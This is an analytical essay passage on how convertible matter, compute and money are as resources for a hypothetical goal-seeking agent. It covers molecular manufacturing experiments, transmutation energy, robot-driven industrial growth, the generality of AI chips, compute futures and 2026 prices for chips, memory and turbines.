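By 2006, experimenters could already remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon with an electric current, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a very sharp tip almost into contact with a surface. Recent experiments come closer to Drexler's proposal because they form bonds by moving molecules into position.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, first singly and then in patterns. It also reports attaching another pair to one already in place to form a chain. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports adding carbon to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it.

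These results are evidence against the view that precise chemistry needs water, since a clean silicon surface stays clean only in a vacuum. They are much weaker evidence against the objection about the short list, because they involve two elements and a handful of reactions, and the products are patterns and short chains on a surface rather than working machines.

Drexler's proposal also requires far greater speed. A microscope that placed one pair of carbon atoms a minute would need nearly 10,000 years to place ten billion carbon atoms, about as many as a single bacterium contains. At a million pairs a second, it would need less than an hour and a half.

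### Molecules, rocks and nuclei

Even a perfect molecular factory could only rearrange the atoms it was given. It could turn coal into diamond, but it couldn't make a silicon chip out of coal, because coal contains very little silicon. "Turning matter into something else" can mean rearranging atoms, sorting them by element, or changing one element into another, and these take very different amounts of energy.

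Rearranging atoms takes at most a few electronvolts per atom. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy of a chemical bond. Splitting quartz into silicon and oxygen, for example, takes at least 8.9 electronvolts per silicon atom, or about 30 million joules per kilogram of silicon. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, compares such minimums with current practice in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). For most materials, the minimum is between a few million and a few tens of millions of joules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so better technology could at most cut their energy use by about half.

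Sorting takes very little energy in theory. About one atom in 50,000 in the Earth's crust is copper, and by the formula for separating mixtures in the previous section, picking out each copper atom takes at least 0.3 electronvolts. In practice, miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, even where copper is unusually concentrated.

To change one element into another, an agent has to alter the nuclei of its atoms, which are held together far more tightly than molecules. We can find the minimum cost of making silicon from iron by comparing masses, since energy and mass are equivalent. An atom of iron-56 has a mass of 55.9349 atomic mass units. Two atoms of silicon-28, which contain the same total number of protons and neutrons, have a mass of 55.9539. The agent has to supply the difference:

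0.0189 units × 931.5 million electronvolts per unit ≈ 17.6 million electronvolts

This is 8.8 million electronvolts per silicon atom, or about 3 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, a million times the energy needed to extract silicon from quartz. A one-gigawatt power station would have to run for almost a year to supply the energy for one tonne.

The energy needed in practice would be much higher, because nobody knows how to do this at anything near the minimum. Some other changes are practical. Nuclear reactors have turned tonnes of uranium into plutonium, a process that starts when a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and releases energy. But such a reaction only turns particular elements into particular others, so it doesn't help an agent that has iron and wants silicon.

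### What a tonne of rock contains

An agent on Earth would rarely need to make silicon from iron, because silicon is the second most common element in the crust. Whether it could do without changing elements altogether depends on what it wants to build. These are rounded estimates for average crust:

| Element | Grams per tonne | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 280,000 | Chips, ordinary solar panels |
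| Aluminium | 82,000 | Power lines |
| Iron | 56,000 | Steel, magnets |
| Carbon | 200 | Plastics, Drexler's diamond-like machines |
| Copper | 60 | Wiring |
| Neodymium | 40 | Strong magnets |
| Dysprosium | 5 | Magnets that stay strong when hot |
| Caesium | 3 | Some thin-film solar cells |
| Silver | 0.08 | Contacts on ordinary solar panels |

Nearly any rock would supply an agent with silicon, but not with useful amounts of silver. Even for Drexler's machines, a coal seam would be more useful than a granite mountain, because they need so much carbon.

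Mines work only because natural processes have already done most of the sorting. Copper miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. According to an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, below about 0.1% the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can pick out. Its atoms are held inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and getting them out would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance, so the details deserve some caution.

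An agent with plenty of energy could break rock into its elements. For quartz, this takes about 14 million joules per kilogram. If other rock takes about the same, an agent that recovered no energy could get a kilogram of copper from 17 tonnes of average crust using about 2.4 × 10¹¹ joules. That is several thousand times the energy needed to get a kilogram of silicon from quartz, but less than a hundredth of the energy needed to make a kilogram of copper from iron. The agent would also get over four tonnes of silicon and more than a tonne of aluminium. This crude method takes less than 3 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram for any element that makes up more than about one part in two million of the crust, which includes everything in the table except silver.

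Agents can often substitute one element for another. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable of equal capacity is thicker but weighs half as much as a copper one. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Dysprosium is harder to replace, since iron-oxide magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that solar panels of one minimal design would use up the world's known caesium reserves before they produced 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world power. Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

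Substitution makes matter more general than it would be if each plan required specific elements. An agent that needs a conductor can usually use something other than copper. But substitutes add weight, reduce performance or take extra design work, so a tonne of copper and a tonne of aluminium are not fungible even for an agent that can use either.

### Matter as fuel

Some matter is also a store of free energy. Nuclei near iron are the most tightly bound, so lighter nuclei release energy when they fuse and the heaviest release it when they split. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules. With no losses, this would be enough to turn 21 kilograms of iron into silicon.

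No reactor can fuse ordinary hydrogen in useful amounts. The Sun does it so slowly that a cubic metre of its core gives off only a few hundred watts. Fusion researchers use heavier forms of hydrogen, such as deuterium, which are much easier to fuse. The deuterium in a litre of seawater could release about as much energy as 300 litres of petrol.

An agent can't get energy from iron by fusing or splitting it. It would have to convert the iron's whole mass into energy, which would release 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, 140 times as much as hydrogen fusion. Iron, hydrogen and gravel would then be equally good fuel. However, no known way of converting whole mass yields more energy than it uses. Matter turns entirely into energy when it meets antimatter, but the agent would first have to make the antimatter, which takes at least as much energy as it gets back. In theory, a small enough black hole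 would radiate away the mass of whatever fell into it, but nobody knows how to make or feed one. For an agent without such technology, the value of matter as fuel depends on which elements it contains.

### Robots and ordinary industry

The convergence argument may not depend on molecular manufacturing. For many goals, an agent only has to turn common materials into power stations, machines and computers, and existing industry can do that with human workers. An agent that replaced those workers with robots could turn rock and sunlight into most of what people now manufacture.

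Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They expect AI to direct human workers first and then to run factories staffed by robots, with nanotechnology coming only after that.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and computers do all the work. If the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time needed to build factories. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take about 20 months.

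The calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can replace human workers. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even if scarcity made minerals much more expensive, growth would hardly slow. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and natural gas could power it for far longer. To protect the climate, the economy could switch from these fuels to solar and nuclear power, and would then double about every two years.

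The main weakness is the starting point, because there are few robots today and Binder himself expects overall production to take several years to double at first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. According to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

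Robot industry also converts matter in a more limited way than Drexler's factories would. It needs ores rather than arbitrary rock, and it can make only what existing processes make. The conversion takes an entire economy, so an agent that controls a few factories still depends on others for parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that robots and chips have much longer supply chains than metals or solar panels, and that these could slow growth by an amount that is hard to estimate. The convergence argument can still hold under these limits, but an agent in this position would want mines, ports and chip plants rather than matter in general.

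### Starting from living cells

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest another route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Living cells are factories that copy themselves from common materials, so such machines are possible. A superintelligence that understood proteins well enough might design new ones, persuade or pay a laboratory to make them, and use them to build more capable molecular machines.

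Drexler proposed a similar first step in 2003, which was to use proteins and other self-assembling molecules in liquid to make tools that could then make better tools. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double in number every couple of hours in good conditions, far faster than Binder's robot economy grows.

Smalley's point about water is a much better objection to this route than to Drexler's finished factories. Cells make wood and bone, but not silicon chips or copper cables. The National Research Council reported some progress beyond the usual biological limits, including enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, and proteins with building blocks not found in nature. These results make the first step more plausible, but the second step, from tools that work in water to tools that can build nearly anything, remains as uncertain as molecular manufacturing itself.

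Biological machines would also need specific elements. Cells consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur, so scrap iron would be nearly useless to them. An agent that wanted fuel, food or medicines might need only modified cells, but one that wanted to prove theorems would still need chips, at least until it found a way to compute well with living tissue.

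### What would settle it

The most useful evidence about molecular manufacturing would be a longer list of what it can build. Experimenters could try to form bonds between many different elements by position alone, and report how often each step fails. If most stable structures could be built this way, with errors rare enough to correct, Smalley's last objection would no longer be convincing. A positional machine that built working parts for a copy of itself would be even stronger evidence. If the methods worked for carbon on silicon but failed for most other combinations, matter would be much less convertible than Bostrom assumes.

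The robot route is easier to test. Engineers could build an industrial site run entirely by robots, supply it with ore and sunlight, and measure how much of its own equipment it can replace. The parts it still had to import would show what an agent would need besides raw matter. If the imports shrank to a few chips and bearings, an agent could turn common ores into most industrial goods without molecular manufacturing. If imports remained a large share of the equipment, an agent would have more reason to seek access to the rest of the economy than to gather more rock.

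## How general computing power is

### One machine for every program

People can turn a chess computer into a theorem prover in a few seconds by loading a different program. Matter is harder to repurpose, since nobody can yet turn granite into whatever a plan requires.

In 1936, Alan Turing explained why a single computer can do many different tasks. He imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. A machine with a table for adding numbers can't sort names. But a table of rules is itself a list of symbols, so another machine can read it from its tape. Turing showed that a single machine could read any other machine's table and carry out the same steps. Nearly every modern processor is universal in this sense, except that its memory is limited.

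This is the main reason to think that compute is the most general resource. A steel mill loses most of its value when a theorem prover takes it over, but a chess computer may lose almost none. In the formula from the first section, *k* is close to 1 for a switch between programs. An agent can use the same machine for any goal that calculation, planning or design can help with.

Universality doesn't guarantee that the machine will finish in time. Suppose an agent can solve a problem only by trying every setting of a row of switches. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a thousand times as much compute lets the agent handle only about ten more switches. A universal machine may also need many steps to imitate one step of a machine built for the job. How general compute is in practice depends on the size of that slowdown.

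### From processors to AI chips

An ordinary processor uses much of its area to fetch instructions, predict which will come next and store data nearby. This lets it run almost any program reasonably well. A graphics chip, or GPU, uses more of its area for arithmetic and works best when performing the same operation on many numbers at once. Google's tensor processors are more specialized still, with large grids of multipliers that suit the matrix calculations in AI models. Each step toward specialization makes the chip faster at some work but worse, or at least less efficient, at the rest.

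Nvidia's GPUs show how this can happen within one product line. Scientific simulations often use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much cruder numbers, some of only four bits. These are the chips' peak double-precision speeds, from *SGEMM-cube* (2025) for the older two and Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, for the others:

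| Nvidia chip, oldest first | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 |
| H100 | 34 |
| B200 | 40 |
| B300 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 33 |

If this arithmetic is what limits a simulation, a job that takes a day on a B200 would take about a month on a B300. From the B200 to the B300, four-bit speed rose by half, to 15,000 trillion operations per second, according to Nvidia. Rubin, a newer and much faster AI chip, recovers most of the lost speed but is still slower than the B200 at such simulations.

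A common defence of such chips is that most simulations spend their time waiting for data from memory, so slower arithmetic hardly matters. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested 131 pieces of scientific code on one of AMD's current chips and found that memory did limit most of them. But they calculate that arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of the 131 on Nvidia's Rubin, and for about 100 on AMD's own MI455X. The researchers all work for AMD, Nvidia's rival, but this result is worse for the AMD chip.

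An AI chip can also imitate double precision by breaking each number into small pieces. To multiply 47 by 36 with a machine that can only multiply single digits, one can calculate 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6, shift the results into the right columns and add them:

1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692

Matching double precision with eight-bit arithmetic means splitting each number into seven or eight pieces, which takes up to 64 multiplications. A method based on remainders needs about 16. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that on the B200 this method outperformed the chip's double-precision units only for large matrices, and that it could triple the memory required. They estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing consists mainly of multiplying matrices large enough to benefit.

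In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that programmers can rewrite many other scientific calculations as matrix multiplications. He calculates from a model that imitation could raise the B300's limit from 1.3 to about 135 trillion operations per second. This is a theoretical ceiling, and he concedes that some common calculations, such as three-dimensional Fourier transforms, would still run several times slower than the chip's memory allows. Both sides accept that the B300 can run the simulations, but they disagree about how much slower it would be, which universality doesn't determine.

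Some users may also be asking for more precision than they need. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) warns that commercial chips are increasingly unsuited to a demanding optical control task that assumes double precision. But the paper assumes double precision as a precaution, because nobody had studied the effect of lower precision well enough. If lower precision is enough, the same AI chips would become more useful for science.

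### What bitcoin miners could reuse

Bitcoin mining chips are highly specialized. Miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when a fixed function, SHA-256, is applied to it twice. A modern mining machine makes more than a hundred trillion guesses a second, but it can't run a chess program. It can still serve many goals indirectly, because its owner can sell the bitcoin it earns.

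Several bitcoin miners shifted towards AI when AI companies began to offer better returns than bitcoin. In July 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, proposed to buy the miner Core Scientific for about $9 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Hive, TeraWulf and Galaxy were also shifting towards AI. Brian Dobson, an analyst at Clear Street, told the magazine that the shift was a major theme among miners with "strong energy asset portfolios".

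This suggests that the valuable part of a mine was its grid connection, along with enough land and permission to use both. An AI data centre needs these as much as a mine does, and so would an aluminium smelter. The mining chips were no use for AI. Core Scientific describes its business as running "purpose-built facilities" for customers' computers alongside its own fleet of mining machines, so it added a new use only for its power and sites.

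Buildings and cooling are harder to classify. Many mines blow outside air over the machines, while the densest AI racks need liquid cooling. A miner can also switch off for an hour when electricity is expensive and lose only an hour's income, but AI customers usually pay for uninterrupted service, which requires backup power. A miner switching to AI can therefore keep the shell of a building but may have to replace much of what is inside.

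CoreWeave began by mining Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, on GPUs, and later rented GPUs out for other kinds of work. A GPU miner can switch businesses by changing its software, while a bitcoin miner has to keep the electricity supply and rebuild from there.

### Memory, distance and Microsoft's fleet

Even identical chips can be good for one job and poor for another because of the memory and network around them. Take an AI model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stored at four bits each. They fill 200 gigabytes. To write each token, which is a word or part of a word, a simple model of this kind has to read all of them. The B300 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so for a single user it can write at most

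8,000 ÷ 200 = 40 tokens per second

Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the chip's arithmetic units could process 18,750 tokens per second. Nearly all of their capacity is idle, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would generate text no faster. Serving hundreds of users together makes much better use of the chip, because each time it loads a parameter, it can apply it to all of their requests.

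During training, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after each step, so a slow link can delay all of them. Operators therefore put the chips in one place with a very fast network, often wherever they can get enough electricity. To serve users, they can instead divide the chips into small groups that each run a copy of the model and hardly need to communicate with each other.

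A training cluster can answer users' questions, but much of its expensive network would then be idle, and the cluster may be far from the users. If they are connected by 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre, the round trip takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay hardly matters for drafting a letter, but it can ruin a fast video game. Some customers also have to keep their data within one country. A cluster built for serving users may be nearly useless for training a large model because its network is slower.

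Cloud companies try to avoid being stuck with the wrong kind of capacity. On Microsoft's earnings call for the quarter to September 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company was building a "fungible fleet". He meant that the fleet could train models, serve them to users, and also run databases, recommendation engines and video streaming, which is mostly generality rather than fungibility.

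Keeping computing power general also takes continual effort. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Nadella said that Microsoft keeps renewing its chips and uses software that works across several types of them. RCR Wireless' *Cloud, AI drive Microsoft's strong growth* quotes him warning against having one big data centre in one region when demand is global, or being unprepared when the kind of demand changes. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that investment decisions can come up to seven years before the capacity is ready, so the company has to guess what work the capacity will be needed for. These statements were made to investors and don't include how much performance Microsoft loses when it moves a machine from one job to another.

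### Selling compute by the hour

Companies already rent out chips by the hour, so an agent with no use for computation can make money from its chips. If an hour of compute were as standardized as a barrel of oil, making money this way would be easier, and buyers could replace one supplier's hours with another's.

There is no such unit yet. Nadella said on the same call that Microsoft had increased the tokens it got from each GPU by over 30% in one quarter for two widely used models. An hour on the same chip can therefore produce very different amounts of useful work, depending on the software.

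In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced plans for compute futures, contracts that fix a price now for compute at a later date. Each contract would represent a month's rent of one type of Nvidia chip, the H100 or the B200, at a price taken from an index. CME's Pete Keavey called compute "the currency of the AI age". In the same announcement, Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data produces the index, said that two companies buying exactly the same capacity could pay wildly different prices. Such differences are a good reason to publish an index, but they also show that compute doesn't yet work much like a currency.

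The CFTC, the US futures regulator, also said in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute may not yet be fungible or standardized enough for a mature futures market, and that prices vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. It expected most contracts to pay out in money, because delivering the compute would be difficult.

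Suppose a company rents chips in Singapore for $1 million a month and buys futures on an index of compute rental prices to protect itself against price rises. If the index rises by 10% but the company's own rent rises by 30%, the futures cover only $100,000 of the extra $300,000. If no chips are available in Singapore, the company receives money from the futures but no compute.

Exchanges haven't agreed on what to measure. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes exchanges partnering with rival index providers. One index launched in October combines five types of Nvidia chip (Bulusu, 2026, *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals*). CME had hoped to start trading compute futures in early October, but the US futures regulator extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading can't start before early 2027, according to UDN's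 *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report based on the *Financial Times*.

These difficulties may be temporary. Crude oil comes in many grades too, and traders made it easier to exchange by agreeing on benchmarks such as West Texas Intermediate. But a benchmark won't make compute easier to store. Li told Semafor, in *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, that compute is hard to store or transport, like oil and electricity. Oil can at least be kept in a tank, but an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. An agent that wants compute next year has to keep chips, which lose value as better ones appear, or depend on someone else's promise to supply it.

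### Where more thinking doesn't help

Some goals depend on facts that no existing data contain. Before 2012, physicists' best theory of particles allowed many values for the mass of the Higgs boson, so a faster computer couldn't have calculated the mass from the theory. Physicists had to build a collider to measure it, though they also needed computers to sort through the collisions.

Other goals require waiting. Halley's Comet will next pass close to the Sun in 2061. An agent that wants to watch it from Earth can use compute to find the date and the best place to stand, but more compute won't bring the comet back sooner. An agent may also need someone else's permission, as CME does for its futures. Compute could help CME answer the regulator's questions, but it can't give CME the right to start trading them.

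We can calculate how much these limits matter for a whole project. Let *p* be the share of its time that goes on computing, and suppose the agent gets *c* times as much compute and can divide the work perfectly. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*c*

If a ten-month project includes four months of computing, ten times as much compute cuts the total to 6.4 months, and no amount of compute can cut it below six.

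The formula assumes that the other six months are fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If better simulations let the researchers skip half their experiments, those six months could become three. Bostrom's argument about extra planning and security also applies, since an agent waiting for a comet could still use a computer to protect its telescope. Compute is therefore useful at some stage of nearly every plan, but beyond a certain point, more of it may help an agent much less than a laboratory, a permit or an earlier start.

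### What would settle it

Engineers could test how general hardware is by running a fixed set of programs on every new chip, including a climate simulation, a database, a chess engine and the training of an AI model. They would compare the energy each program used with what it used on the best chip for that program. If the extra energy stayed small, AI companies' growing stock of chips would be nearly as general as universality suggests. If it kept growing, an agent with a different goal would have less reason to want those chips, except to sell or rent them out.

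Cloud operators could publish how often they move machines between training, serving users and other work, and how much performance they lose each time. Rental prices would also help. If they converged across providers for the same chip on the same terms, that would be good evidence that compute was becoming fungible, at least for chips of one type.

The hardest thing to measure is how much different goals benefit from extra compute. Funders could give ten times the usual compute to a varied sample of projects, such as a drug trial, a bridge, a proof and a court case, and compare their progress with that of similar projects that got no extra compute. The teams would need to be free to redesign their work around the extra compute, because otherwise the test would not count the experiments that compute could have let them skip.

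## What money can buy today: compute, electricity and factories

In the first section, a theorem prover sold a steel mill for $35 million and lost an assumed 10% of the money converting it into working compute. In late 2026 the real loss would depend on how much the prover spent and how soon it needed the machines.

The four largest cloud companies are a good test of what money can buy because they are trying to turn enormous sums into compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings, to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

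The forecast had been slightly higher in July. Microsoft had the money, but it then cut its own plans by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries".

### Renting by the hour

Renting existing chips is the quickest way to turn money into compute. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions for Nvidia's H100 stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53.

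At the lower price, $10,000 rents eight H100s for 19 days, and $10 million rents a thousand of them for five months. $10 billion would rent more than 400,000 for a year at that price, but an order that size would almost certainly raise it.

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had already risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in showing strong demand. Rents fell in the first quarter and recovered from the spring, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data. An agent that rented in March got more compute for its money than one that waited until October.

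Even the six-year-old A100 chip cost more to rent than it had in January. Higher rents give owners a reason to keep old chips running, so some extra supply can appear quickly. But a new renter mostly gets time on chips that someone else would have used.

### Memory comes first

An agent that wants compute for years may prefer to own its chips. But AI chips need very fast memory beside them, and their servers need ordinary memory too. Both are types of DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on.

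TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives the contract price of one common DRAM chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. Jeongku Choi, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, says buyers now compete to secure supplies rather than haggle over price.

A high bid doesn't always secure memory chips. Long-term agreements with price caps cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). A company that signed such an agreement can get memory for less than a newcomer is willing to pay, so money a buyer committed last year can buy more than the same sum offered today.

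It is unclear whether supply will improve soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter as manufacturers expand and improve their factories. Both could be right if manufacturers are sending more to customers with contracts and less to everyone else. Otherwise TrendForce's forecast seems more plausible, because manufacturers have little reason to cut production of such a profitable product by that much.

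Engineers can sometimes work around a shortage that money can't remove. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve for one of its future chips, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. The memory would cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because each stack needs a base layer regardless of its height.

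### Buildings, turbines and factories

Chips also need a building with enough electricity. Fitzgerald reports that Meta is helping to fund data centres in Texas and Louisiana, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. So one of the richest companies in the world will wait about two years for the first site and three for the second.

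A company can also reserve supplies that don't exist yet by promising to buy them. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These promises make it harder for Alphabet to change its plans. They also work only if suppliers trust Alphabet to pay, so a newcomer with the same amount of cash might have to pay more of it in advance.

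The simplest way to buy electricity is through a connection to the grid. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that grids and power plants are reaching their limits in some parts of the United States, and that there are some halts on building new data centres. A buyer can't get around a halt by offering more money, but can look for a site elsewhere.

The alternative is to generate electricity on site, often with gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). By October it expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract. Its average price per kilowatt would be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Only about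 a fifth of its roughly 100 customers run data centres, so an agent that wants turbines for computing has to compete with many buyers who want them for other purposes.

Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that new orders had slowed by then. That could mean demand was easing, or just that fewer buyers wanted to commit to a turbine they would receive in 2031. An agent in a hurry could offer another customer money for its place in the queue or buy an existing power plant. Either would get the agent electricity sooner, but would take it from whoever would otherwise have used it.

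The slowest option is to build the factories that make the scarce parts. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, so the owner of a new factory also has to wait for equipment. The big memory manufacturers have already started building, but their main new plants won't begin production until 2028, according to a Counterpoint analyst in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

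Buying an existing factory is faster than building one, but it can still take a long time. GE Vernova has agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes equipment for high-voltage grids, and expects to complete the purchase late in 2027. The purchase will give GE Vernova control of Trench's output without immediately increasing it.

| What the buyer wants | Price in late 2026 | Wait | What is scarce |
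|---|---|---|---|
| An H100 for an hour | $2.74 to $3.53 | Hours to weeks | Chips that nobody is using |
| An AI chip to own | Negotiated privately | Depends on the buyer's place in the queue | Fast memory |
| Memory | $1.90 per gigabit on average | Main new factories open in 2028 | Factory capacity |
| Two very large data centres | $41 billion | Two to three years | Power, equipment and builders |
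| A gas turbine | Nearly 50% more per kilowatt than in 2025 | Up to five years | Turbine factories |
| A new chip factory | Tens of billions of dollars | Several years | Specialized machines |

The wait given for rented chips is a rough estimate and depends on how many the buyer wants. The waits also overlap, since a company can order turbines while it puts up the building. But a data centre can't open until the last essential part arrives, so paying to speed up everything else may not help it open any sooner.

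### When more money mostly raises the price

Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price by its elasticity:

elasticity of supply = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

If a 10% higher price leads suppliers to offer 10% more, the elasticity is 1. If they can't offer any more, it is 0.

Suppose a region has 1,000 chips for rent, and ten companies each spend $300 an hour on them. The price is $3 per chip per hour, so each company gets 100 chips. Then a theorem prover arrives with $3,000 an hour to spend, as much as the ten companies combined. If the companies keep spending the same amount and no chips are added, the price doubles to $6. The prover gets 500 chips, half of what its money would have rented at the old price, and each company is left with 50.

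If the prover brings *M* dollars an hour, the number of chips it gets is

1,000 × *M* ÷ (3,000 + *M*)

With $27,000 an hour, it would get 900 chips at $30 each. It would be spending nine times as much for less than twice as many chips, and it could not get more than 1,000 however much it spent.

If suppliers can respond, the prover does better. These are the results when it spends $3,000 an hour and the elasticity stays the same as the price rises:

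| Elasticity of supply | New price per hour | Chips for rent | Chips the prover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.2 | $5.35 | 1,122 | 561 |
| 1 | $4.24 | 1,414 | 707 |
| 5 | $3.37 | 1,782 | 891 |

If we value the chips at the old price, the share of value kept, *k* in the first section's formula, is 0.5 in the first row and 0.89 in the last. In that formula, *k* is fixed for each pair of resources, but for money and chips it falls as the sum spent grows. A small buyer hardly moves the price, so it keeps nearly all the value of its money.

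Memory had an elasticity near the bottom of this range in 2026. Revenue from DRAM grew by 24.5% in the third quarter, to over $192 billion, as Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports. Counterpoint estimates that the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%. The average price must then have risen by

1.245 ÷ 1.04 − 1 ≈ 20%

This gives an elasticity of about 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The estimate is crude because the revenue and shipment figures come from different research firms. TrendForce has also estimated that contract prices rose by about 40% that quarter, which would make the elasticity 0.1. Manufacturers had probably planned much of the extra output before prices rose, so the true response to price may have been smaller still.

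DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*, and more than quadrupled over the next twelve months. Most of the increase came from higher prices. Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). By the second quarter, manufacturers' stocks were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), so manufacturers couldn't meet the extra demand from inventory either.

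Much of the memory that AI companies buy would otherwise have gone into other products. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%. Samsung, which sells both memory and phones, made a record profit while its phone business lost money.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies will increase their capital spending by half in 2027, and that the share spent on memory and storage chips will rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and storage, leaving $53 for everything else, including processors, buildings and power. In 2027 they would spend $150, but $102 would go on memory and storage, leaving only $48 for everything else.

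The forecast may well be too high. Alphabet said servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and memory and storage are only part of that. But even a much smaller increase would mean that a good deal of the new money went to higher memory prices.

If agents with very different goals all want compute, as the convergence thesis predicts, they will bid against one another, and each will get less for its money than it would have got alone. So the more accurately the thesis predicts what agents buy, the less we should rely on today's prices to estimate how much they could get.

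### What a Chinese company can't buy

Sellers normally don't care whose money they receive, but governments can restrict whom they sell to. US export rules prohibit the sale and direct shipment of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) explains. If a Chinese company and a US company offered Nvidia the same sum for these chips, Nvidia could lawfully accept only the US company's offer, even though their dollars are interchangeable.

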